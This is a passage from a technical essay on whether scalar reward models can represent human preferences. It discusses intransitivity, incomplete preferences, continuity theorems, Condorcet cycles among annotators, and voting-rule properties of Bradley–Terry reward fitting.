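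Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened for intransitivity. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, a second set in which all gambles had the same average winnings, and a third with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student chose between every pair 20 times. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student, which is about what chance would produce. The test was reasonably powerful, since in simulations it rejected 77% of randomly drawn alternatives to the hypothesis.

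Passing the test doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and have the reverse cycle the other half. They would then pick each alternative 50% of the time in every pair, which satisfies every triangle inequality, although their preferences are never transitive. Tversky's fourth participant, who described an intransitive rule in words, also passes the test. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out another assumption, that people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. If a ranking instead lasts for a whole session, the answers within that session are related, and the overall frequencies lose this information.

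Later analyses have found more evidence of real cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews the history of Tversky's data. Tversky's test rejected transitive majorities for five of the eight participants. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and their corrected version rejected transitive majorities for only one participant. More accurate methods now reject them for three. A Bayesian analysis from 2014 found strong evidence against transitive majorities for six participants and against any mixture of transitive rankings for three. In four replications, there was strong evidence against transitive majorities for over 20% of participants and against such mixtures for about a quarter.

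Ranyard and colleagues then fitted two models that allow cycles. One uses a threshold, like the employer's rule. The other weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, each on its own curved scale. For two thirds of the participants about whom they could make predictions, the best-fitting model implies cyclic majorities.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used a different kind of lottery. Suppose A pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each amount equally likely. All three pay 5 dollars on average, but A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna built lotteries on this principle and found that for some of them a cycle was the most common pattern, even after allowing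 for random but transitive choice.

Together, the studies suggest that a minority of people have real cycles over gambles like Tversky's, and that more do when the alternatives lead people to compare one attribute at a time. Since the researchers chose the gambles to provoke cycles, we cannot use these rates to estimate how often an annotator cycles over chatbot responses.

### What each reading means for a reward

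If a person has one fixed ranking and makes random errors, an ordinal reward exists, and more verdicts will reveal it.

If a person's ranking changes over time, a reward function can represent their judgements at each moment, but there may be none that represents the pooled judgements. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the professor's pooled choices would give the three meeting places equal rewards, although the professor is never indifferent between them. The remedy is to record what the ranking depends on, here the day of the week, and let the reward depend on it too. An annotator's ranking might depend on the criterion they are using or the purpose they have in mind for the response.

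If the cycles are real, no reward function can represent the person's preferences, and collecting more data will not change that. To represent them, a model would have to take both responses as input and predict the choice directly.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the same person to compare three or more responses to one prompt repeatedly.

### Cups of coffee and the limits of discrimination

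Indifference can also fail to be transitive even when strict preference is transitive. In 1956, Luce described someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose this person is given several hundred cups, ranging from one lump to five, each with slightly more sugar than the previous one. They cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

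Luce called such a preference a semiorder. Its natural representation is a score with a threshold:

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + 1.

On a finite set, as Scott and Suppes proved in 1958, this representation exists exactly when nothing is better than itself and two further conditions hold:

- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then every D satisfies A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

The second condition requires the same threshold for all alternatives, which may be unrealistic. A reader might easily rank three short answers, A above B and B above C, but find a long technical answer D so hard to assess that it seems neither better nor worse than any of them. With a single threshold of 1, A would score more than 2 above C, so D could not be within 1 of both A and C.

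Two functions solve this problem. Each alternative gets an interval from low(A) to high(A), and

A ≻ B exactly when low(A) > high(B).

The technical answer's interval is wide and overlaps the other three. *Continuous representation of a preference relation on a connected topological space* (Chateauneuf, 1987) shows when both functions can be continuous on a connected space. One requirement is that if A is better than B, B is not worse than C, and C is better than D, then A is better than D. This holds for intervals because low(A) > high(B) ≥ low(C) > high(D). The other requirements are a stronger kind of separability and a continuity condition on two rankings derived from the preference.

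The Bradley–Terry model has no threshold below which differences in reward go unnoticed. Suppose the drinker cannot tell cup X from Y or Y from Z, and so picks either cup in those pairs half the time, but picks X over Z 95% of the time. The best-fitting rewards then predict that X beats Y and Y beats Z 66% of the time each, and that X beats Z 79% of the time. These rewards rank the cups correctly by sweetness, but they imply preferences between neighbouring cups that the drinker doesn't have, and they understate the drinker's preference for X over Z.

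A threshold on a single criterion does not produce strict cycles. The employer's rule does because it uses a second criterion whenever the difference on the first is below the threshold.

### Indifferent or unable to compare?

The reader mentioned earlier found that one goldfish poem had better rhymes and the other a better idea, and had no view on how to weigh the two. The small-improvement test can check whether this reader is merely indifferent. A is the poem with better rhymes, and B is the other. A⁺ is A with one clumsy rhyme repaired, so the reader clearly prefers A⁺ to A. If A and B were equal in value, A⁺ would be better than B. If the reader still has no preference between A⁺ and B, then A and B were not equal.

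The test rules out exact equality, but it doesn't establish incomparability, because a person with a threshold can give the same answers. For example, if the threshold is 1 and A scores 0, B scores 0.5 and A⁺ scores 1.2, the person prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. A second noticeable improvement tests whether a single threshold is enough. The twice-improved poem scores more than 2 above A, and B scores at most 1 above A, so the reader must prefer the twice-improved poem to B. If the reader still has no preference, either the threshold varies between poems or the poems are truly incomparable.

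### Several utilities instead of one

In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness from utility theory and asked how much of a preference relation a single function could still represent. An Aumann utility gives A a higher value than B whenever A is strictly better, and equal values when the two are equally good. The converse fails because A can also have a higher value than B when the two are incomparable. Levin's weighted sum of continuous functions, built for a relation that compares only responses to the same prompt, is an Aumann utility.

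A set U of utilities can represent the preference exactly, including its gaps:

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

Suppose the reader scores the poems for rhyme and idea, giving A (8, 4), B (5, 7) and A⁺ (8.5, 4). With a separate utility for each criterion, A⁺ is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. Adding the scores with equal weights gives totals of 12, 12 and 12.5, so A and B tie even though they are incomparable, and A⁺ ranks above B. With a little more weight on the idea, B ranks above both. All these weighted sums are Aumann utilities, and the reader's preferences give no reason to choose one over another.

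Özgür Evren and Efe Ok studied such sets systematically in 2011. Every transitive preference in which each alternative is at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of utilities. For each alternative z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise. If A ≽ B, then A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so every u_z gives A at least as high a value as B. Conversely, if every u_z gives A at least as high a value as B, then u_B(A) ≥ u_B(B) = 1, so A ≽ B. These functions are usually discontinuous. Some set of continuous utilities represents the preference under further conditions, for example when the space is second-countable and locally compact and the relation A ≽ B is preserved under limits in both alternatives at once.

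### What a forced label does to an incomparable pair

Regenwetter and colleagues point out that forced choices impose completeness on each answer, so an experiment that uses them cannot test transitivity separately from completeness. Five alternatives have only 120 complete rankings without ties, but more than a thousand times as many transitive relations.

When an annotator cannot compare two items, the label depends on how they pick. Suppose the reader tosses one coin to choose between poems A and B and another to choose between A⁺ and B, but always prefers A⁺ to A. With probability one quarter, the reader picks A over B and B over A⁺. Together with A⁺ over A, these labels form a cycle, although the reader's actual preferences are transitive.

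If the reader repeats the comparisons and picks A⁺ over A 95% of the time, the frequencies are 50%, 50% and 95%, the same as for the three cups of coffee. Bradley–Terry therefore gives the same rewards, with poem B midway between A and A⁺. The middle cup belongs between the other two because its sugar content is between theirs, but the reader doesn't judge B to be better than A or worse than A⁺.

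The reader might instead settle every hard case by habit, such as always picking the better rhymes. The labels are then complete and transitive, and a reward can fit them perfectly. But the reward will represent the habit as a preference as firm as any other, and a chatbot trained on it will favour rhymes over ideas every time. A "can't compare" button, separate from "equally good", would avoid this but would leave fewer strict preferences to train on.

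### Do scalar rewards misdescribe human values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a basic flaw in representing human values by a reward. One of its examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. People may have no single scale for weighing freedom against security, but a scalar reward assumes that they always do. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

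Their criticism also applies to complete preferences. People construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, but a number records only the verdict. A model that has learned only verdicts may therefore generalise to new cases in ways that people would reject. As an alternative, they describe human decisions in three stages: evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where possible, and then decide, with some pairs left unranked. Vector-valued rewards, interval-valued utilities and networks of conditional preferences could all represent these incomplete preferences.

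One reply is that a scalar only has to approximate human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call utility functions "at best, *approximate* representations". They also credit rewards with being compact, whereas a long list of comparisons is not.

The approximation can be very good for choosing a single response. An Aumann utility never reverses a strict preference, so the judge never considers the highest-scoring of ten responses worse than another of the ten. The utility only adds a ranking where the judge had no strict preference. A poorly chosen functional form can still limit which responses can rank first. If three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values, none is better than another on both, but no weighted sum ever puts the balanced response first.

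The reply is weaker when the sizes of reward differences or average rewards matter. Training gives incomparable responses a definite reward difference, and reinforcement learning trades that difference against others as if it measured a difference in value. People also cannot use a single reward number to pick out the hard cases they should decide themselves, since two responses with equal rewards could be equally good or incomparable. These problems probably do little harm in choosing between two explanations of why the sky is blue, and more in advising someone whether to emigrate.

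### Schmeidler's theorem: continuity can force completeness

In 1971 David Schmeidler proved that requiring a judge's preference to be continuous can rule out preferential gaps altogether.

Continuity has so far meant that the alternatives at least as good as a given one form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. If preferences are complete, the strictly better alternatives and the strictly worse ones then form open sets, because each is the complement of one of the closed sets. Without completeness, openness is a separate condition. Schmeidler (1971) showed that if a transitive preference on a connected space satisfies both the closedness and openness conditions, and ranks at least one alternative strictly above another, it is complete.

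*Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) gives a three-step proof. Each step uses the fact that in a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed must be the whole space.

**Step 1.** If x ≻ y, then every z satisfies z ≻ y or x ≻ z. The set of z that satisfy this contains x, and it is open because it is a union of two open sets. It is also closed, because it equals the set of z with z ≽ y or x ≽ z. If z ≽ y but not z ≻ y, then z ties with y, so x ≻ z. Likewise, if x ≽ z but not x ≻ z, then z ties with x, so z ≻ y. The set is therefore the whole space.

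**Step 2.** Suppose v and w are incomparable, and take any x ≻ y. By step 1, x ≻ v or v ≻ y. If x ≻ v, applying step 1 to this pair gives x ≻ w or w ≻ v. But w ≻ v is impossible because v and w are incomparable, so x is better than both v and w. If v ≻ y, the same argument shows that both v and w are better than y.

**Step 3.** Suppose x is better than both v and w. Then the set of alternatives better than both is non-empty and open. It is also closed, because it equals the set of z with z ≽ v and z ≽ w. To see that these sets are equal, note that if such a z tied with v, then v ≽ w would follow, and v and w would be comparable. The same holds if z tied with w. Since the set is non-empty, open and closed, it is the whole space, so v would be better than itself, which is impossible. If y is worse than both, the same argument works with the order reversed.

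### Which condition gives way

Therefore, if a judge has transitive preferences, strictly prefers at least one alternative to another, and cannot compare some pair of alternatives, then either the preferences violate one of the two continuity conditions or the space of alternatives is disconnected.

Most theories of incomplete preference drop the requirement that strict-preference sets be open. Suppose the reader scores poems for rhyme and idea, and prefers one poem to another when it scores at least as well on both and strictly better on one. The "at least as good" sets are closed, but a poem scoring (5, 6) is better than one scoring (5, 5), while one scoring (4.99, 6) is incomparable with it. In 2013 Georgios Gerasimou called such a preference fragile, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can turn some strict preference into incomparability. He proved that every incomplete, transitive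 preference on a connected space is fragile if it has such closed sets and some strict preference. Gerasimou considers fragility undesirable because a marginal change should not make a clear preference disappear.

Any set of continuous utilities produces closed sets, so an incomplete preference it represents on the whole embedding space is fragile if it includes any strict comparison. The fragility may affect only borderline cases. Suppose one poem beats another when its weighted sum is at least as high for every weight on rhyme from 30% to 70%, and higher for some. Then (4.99, 6) does beat (5, 5). An arbitrarily small change can make two such poems incomparable only if they tie at a weight of 30% or 70%.

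The reader could instead prefer a poem only if it is strictly better in both rhyme and idea. The "better" sets are then open, but the "at least as good" sets are no longer closed. The poems (5.01, 6) and (5.001, 6) both beat (5, 5), but the limit of such poems, (5, 6), does not. Khan and Uyanık call such a preference flimsy, meaning that some gap in it disappears after an arbitrarily small change.

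The third option is a disconnected space. Suppose the alternatives form two separate pieces, and the judge prefers everything in one piece to everything in the other but never compares alternatives within a piece. This preference is transitive and satisfies both continuity conditions. Finitely many texts always form a disconnected space, so Schmeidler's theorem does not constrain an annotator who judges only actual texts. It applies when a developer extends the annotator's preferences to the whole space of embeddings.

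### Continuity and cycles

Related theorems derive transitivity instead of completeness. Step 1 of the proof needs only semi-transitivity, which means that a strict preference still holds when we replace either alternative with one that is equally good. Transitivity of strict preference then follows. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, step 1 gives z ≻ y or x ≻ z, and the first contradicts y ≻ z. In 1965 Hugo Sonnenschein proved that a complete, continuous and semi-transitive preference on a connected space is transitive. Khan and Uyanık show that even without assuming completeness, semi-transitivity and both continuity conditions make the preference complete and transitive if indifference is transitive and there is at least one strict preference.

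These theorems mean that continuity can be tested when combined with other assumptions, although no finite set of choices could refute continuity on its own. Suppose the alternatives are the non-negative numbers and a judge never rates two different numbers as equally good. Such a judge is semi-transitive. If the judge picks 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2, the preference cannot be continuous.

These theorems do not apply to the coffee drinker, because preferences with a threshold violate semi-transitivity. The drinker strictly prefers the first cup to a second that is just sweet enough to taste different, and is indifferent between the second and a slightly less sweet third, but does not strictly prefer the first to the third.

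A continuous preference can also contain strict cycles. Suppose a judge compares two responses by cubing their difference on the first criterion and adding their difference on the second. Let X be (0, 4), Y be (1, 2) and Z be (2, 0). X beats Y because −1 + 2 is positive, and Y beats Z for the same reason, but Z beats X because −8 + 4 is negative. This is an example of Tversky's additive difference model, a version of which Ranyard and colleagues fitted to the gambles. The judge's rule compares every pair, and small changes in the responses change the sum only slightly. Continuity therefore doesn't rule out cycles unless the preference is also semi-transitive.

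In a disconnected space, a complete and continuous preference without ties can still be cyclic. Khan and Uyanık give an example with three separate intervals. Within each interval, larger numbers are better, but everything in the second interval beats everything in the first, everything in the third beats everything in the second, and everything in the first beats everything in the third. Such a preference cannot have a cycle if the space has only one or two connected pieces. If the embeddings of actual responses fall into three or more clusters, continuity within each cluster does not prevent a cycle among the clusters.

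## Cycles that arise from pooling annotators

A group of annotators can produce a preference cycle even if each of them ranks the responses consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century, and a cycle of majority preferences is now called a Condorcet cycle. The paradox matters for reward models because they are usually trained on the pooled judgements of many people.

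### Three consistent annotators

Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt:

- Ann: A, then B, then C
- Bob: B, then C, then A
- Cleo: C, then A, then B

Ann and Cleo prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cleo prefer C to A. A randomly chosen annotator therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. The professor whose nearest meeting place changed from day to day produced the same frequencies without any pooling.

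Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add along every chain, so they must sum to zero around the cycle. Here each of the three log-odds is ln 2, so their sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

As with the professor, the best-fitting reward gives all three alternatives the same score. If some other set of scores fitted best, shifting it one or two places around the cycle would give two more sets that fit equally well, because the frequencies are the same at every step. Averaging the three sets gives every alternative the same score, and the average fits at least as well because the loss is convex. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that could predict 2/3 for each pair would have a loss of 0.637. No scalar reward can avoid this difference of 0.057 nats (the unit for losses in natural logarithms) per pair of distinct responses, however much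 data the developer collects.

### When the majority has a reward

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider a finite set of responses with no tied pairs. They require the reward to match only the direction of each majority, so r(A) > r(B) whenever more than half of the annotators prefer A to B. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without cycles or ties, the majority relation is complete and transitive, so each response's reward can be the number of other responses it beats by majority.

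Bradley–Terry also has to match the size of each majority. It can fail to do so for a pool without cycles, even if it fits every annotator exactly. Suppose half of the annotators choose according to Bradley–Terry with rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other half see no difference and choose at random. The pool then picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 75%. Given the first two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts 88% for the third. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.86, whereas an exact fit requires a sum of zero.

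### How likely cycles are

The simplest model of a pool assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With three annotators and three responses, a cycle arises only if the other two annotators hold the two rotations of the first one's ranking. The probability of this is 2/36, or 5.6%, and it rises toward about 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

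Adding responses has a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators and *n* responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. For three annotators, we can see why by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, and the rankings within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300.

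Impartial culture is unrealistic because some responses are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. Each annotator ranks the responses from the top down by repeatedly drawing one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. If all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows, though the constants now depend on the limits and the number of annotators.

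Under the Luce model used by Liu and colleagues, the share of the whole population that prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so a reward function represents the population's preferences exactly. The cycles come from sampling only a few annotators, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights, they disappear as the panel grows. The model therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' broader conclusion that rewards cannot fully capture human preferences.

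A cycle can persist in a large population only if it contains groups with opposing rankings, like those of Ann, Bob and Cleo. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible divisions of a population among these rankings produce a cycle. This estimate treats every division as equally likely, but real annotators share many standards, such as a preference for correct answers. They may also disagree along only one dimension. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if the options can be arranged on a line so that, on either side of a favourite, each voter likes options less the further away they are. This condition holds for annotators who differ only in their preferred answer length.

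A cycle also doesn't always affect which response is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, so a developer who only wants the best response can ignore the cycle. Under the Luce model, however, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n with many. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice annotators usually rank only a few responses.

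### Cycle rates in judgements of AI responses

Most recent measurements concern language models that act as judges, a common substitute for human annotators. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare chatbots' answers to the same instructions. They presented each pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three models as judges of long answers to questions.

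| Judge | Rate of intransitive judgements | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

A judge who tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because Jahan and colleagues leave out triples in which one answer wins both of its comparisons. Such triples cannot contain a cycle. All five judges are far less capable than current models.

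Pooling over instructions can remove cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 chatbots, apparently because the cycles on single instructions ran in different directions and cancelled out.

Researchers disagree about what causes a model's cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats them mainly as random errors and filters out the judgements responsible, but acknowledges that this can discard valid preferences, for example when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model can switch between several consistent rankings, so its pooled answers form cycles as Ann, Bob and Cleo's do. The remedy depends on the cause, because more samples would average out random errors but would only measure a mixture of rankings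 more precisely.

Cycles can also arise from pooling criteria instead of annotators. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on which of two language models is better, using three metrics at a time. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The search covered many combinations of models and metrics in each subject, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical combination contains one.

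Most datasets of human preferences contain only two responses per prompt, so they cannot contain cycles. Xing's test on Chatbot Arena is indirect evidence, because it pooled human votes over many prompts and compared chatbots rather than single responses. A single score per chatbot missed the win rates by about 0.003 bits per vote. For the cycle of Ann, Bob and Cleo, the gap is 0.082 bits (0.057 nats), about 27 times as large. If strong cycles exist among people's judgements of chatbots, they are either rare or hidden by the averaging over prompts.

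### What a richer embedding reveals

Whether a reward model encounters a cycle depends on its embedding, because responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to divide a reward model's loss into two parts. They assume that each annotator follows Bradley–Terry with their own rewards. Let p be the pool's choice probability for a pair of responses, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. The excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a model that predicts every p exactly, is then

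excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Δr is the reward difference. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost by merging responses. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining probabilities are from any that a scalar reward could produce. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all pairs that the embedding merges.

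For example, suppose an embedding gives A and C the same vector but keeps B separate. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so the merged response beats B exactly half the time. This removes the cycle, and equal rewards fit the merged preferences perfectly. The whole loss of 0.057 per distinct pair is then embedding loss, whereas it would be agreement cost if the embedding separated all three responses.

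Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. For a triple of responses, let S be the sum of the log-odds around it, computed from p̃, and let κ be the smallest of the three values of p̃(1 − p̃). Then

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) · average of κS².

The proof first shows that an error of size *e* in a pair's log-odds costs at least p̃(1 − p̃)e²/2. Reward differences around a triple add up to zero, so the three errors must add up to S. Their squares must then add up to at least S²/3, and averaging over all triples gives the bound. It applies to rewards whose predictions are never more lopsided than p̃. For Ann, Bob and Cleo, with responses drawn at random with replacement, the bound is 0.012 and the actual cost is 0.038. (The cost is below 0.057 because a third of the draws compare a response with itself.)

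If each larger embedding keeps all the information in the smaller ones, adding dimensions can separate responses but not merge them. Dong and colleagues show that, as dimensions are added under this condition, their lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while their lower bound on the frequency of strong cycles rises or stays the same. They conclude that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset and can lie between the extremes.

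They tested this on simulated data and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). The embeddings came from a pretrained sentence encoder. On all the datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

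The last result cannot come from the tradeoff alone. A richer embedding of this kind can reproduce every reward that a coarser one allows, and the ideal loss does not depend on the embedding, so enriching the embedding never raises the lowest achievable total. If the measured total rose, the fitted rewards were not the best possible ones, perhaps because gradient descent had not converged. In the experiments on direct preference optimization, the researchers held the chatbot fixed instead of retraining it for each embedding, which could have the same effect. The split is still useful for diagnosis because it shows whether a better embedding could reduce the loss, but it gives no reason to merge responses to keep disagreements out of a reward model's input.

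Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the embedding and the reward together, while the chatbot shifts towards high-reward responses, would find a good balance. They prove that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to shrink from one round to the next. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss grew. They also prove that the process can settle only when all the responses the chatbot still produces have the same reward, and they call this outcome degenerate. However, successful training would also end this way if the remaining responses were all equally good.

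These cycles can occur even when every annotator's reward is continuous. The pool's choice probabilities are then continuous too, so replacing A, B and C with sufficiently similar responses preserves all three majorities and produces another cycle.

### What the fitted reward measures

When no reward represents the pool, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward still has a definite meaning. It ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation back to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering any one reward slightly makes no difference, which requires that

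average of σ(r(A) − r(Z)) over alternatives Z = Borda score of A.

The left side increases with r(A), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can give each response any reward. In the cycle of Ann, Bob and Cleo, every response has a Borda score of 1/2, so all the rewards are equal. The theorem also explains why Bradley–Terry ranked B first in Xing's example. A won a majority against each rival, but its average win rate was 60%, while B's was 64%.

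Borda scores depend on which alternatives the annotators see. Suppose five annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The developer then adds a reworded copy of C. Annotators rank the copy equal to C and pick either with equal probability when they must choose between them.

| Response | Average win rate, one version of C | Average win rate, two versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 71% |
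| B | 64% | 76% |
| C | 14% | 26% each |

Adding a second version of C moves the highest reward from A to B, although no annotator has changed their mind and five of the seven still rank A first. The fitted reward now ranks B over A over C, an order no annotator holds. This is a practical problem because chatbots easily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives responses in crowded parts of the embedding space less weight in the loss. It guarantees that adding a near-copy barely changes the other rewards, but only relative to a chosen measure of distance between responses.

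The Borda count favours responses that are acceptable against many alternatives over those that a narrow majority likes best. This can be a reasonable compromise, though critics say it rewards blandness. Developers who reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training switch to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A then comes first with either one or two versions of C. But the Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one.

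Neither rule measures average benefit. If every annotator values A above B by 1, Bradley–Terry annotators pick A 73% of the time. The pool also picks A 73% of the time if half its annotators value A above B by 10 and the other half value B above A by 0.15. The average benefit of A is then nearly five times as large, but the reward gap is still 1.

### Unanimous preferences that a linear reward reverses

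Two of the axioms economists use to judge voting rules apply directly to rewards. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards must give the same ranking. The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second, as the example with seven annotators shows.

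Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of other convex losses, can violate both if the reward is a linear function of a fixed embedding. This can happen even if each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same embedding. In that case, any one annotator's reward respects every unanimous preference, but training can still pick one that doesn't.

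For example, the three responses at the start of their proof, X, Y and Z, have embeddings (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Three quarters of annotators weight the coordinates by 1 and 10, so they rank X over Y over Z. The rest use weights of −11 and 10 and rank them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit to these comparisons has weights of about 0.76 and 0, so the second coordinate has no effect on the fitted reward, even though both groups value it.

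Suppose we add a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, V and W, where V is 0.02 lower than W on the first coordinate and 0.01 higher on the second. Both groups prefer V. But V and W are so close together that this comparison hardly changes the fit, and the fitted reward ranks W higher. The fit mostly reflects comparisons between responses that are far apart, so the fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference between similar ones.

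*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that both violations can still occur with a more flexible reward that is a polynomial of limited degree. If the comparisons cover all directions in the embedding space evenly, the reward preserves unanimous preferences but may not preserve majority preferences.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals happen with human rankings. Their data come from an experiment in which each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 of these groups at a time, using 768-dimensional embeddings. The reward reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences.

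Nasipuri and colleagues then removed enough majority preferences to break any cycles, and fitted a linear reward with a method that directly penalises reversals. The reversal rates fell to 0.4% and 1.7%. Most of the reversals were therefore due to the Bradley–Terry loss, since a linear reward on the same embedding could avoid them. But the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the advantage may be smaller on new statements.

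## What can replace a single reward when preferences are not transitive

Nasipuri and colleagues broke the cycles in their data before fitting a reward. The alternative is to keep the cycles and assign a number to each pair of responses instead of to each individual response. In 1974 the economist Wayne Shafer showed that a continuous preference can be represented this way even when it is not transitive.

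### A number for each pair

The representation is a function k that changes sign when the two alternatives swap places, and is positive when the judge prefers the first:

k(A, B) = −k(B, A), and k(A, B) > 0 exactly when A ≻ B.

A function with the first property is called skew-symmetric. If the judge has a utility function u, then k(A, B) = u(A) − u(B) is one such function, as *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) notes. Other skew-symmetric functions can represent a cycle, because k(A, B), k(B, C) and k(C, A) can all be positive.

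*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) states Shafer's theorem for any complete and continuous preference over bundles of goods. When a distance defines closeness, a continuous k exists exactly when the preference is complete and every strict preference A ≻ B still holds after any small enough change to both alternatives at once. To construct k, let D(A, B) be the distance from the pair (A, B) to the set of pairs whose first member is not strictly better. D is continuous, and it is positive exactly when A ≻ B. So k(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(B, A) is continuous, skew-symmetric and positive exactly when A ≻ B. The condition is also necessary, since a continuous k that is positive at one pair is positive at all nearby pairs.

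The earlier definition of a continuous preference varies only one alternative at a time. This is equivalent to varying both at once when preferences are complete and transitive, but not in general. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and larger numbers are better within each interval. Every number in the lower interval beats every number in the upper one, except that x ties with 2 + x whenever x is above 0. This preference meets the earlier definition, but no continuous k can represent it. Since 1/n ties with 2 + 1/n for every n, k is zero at each of these pairs, and continuity would make it zero at their limit, (0, 2). But k must be positive there because 0 beats 2.

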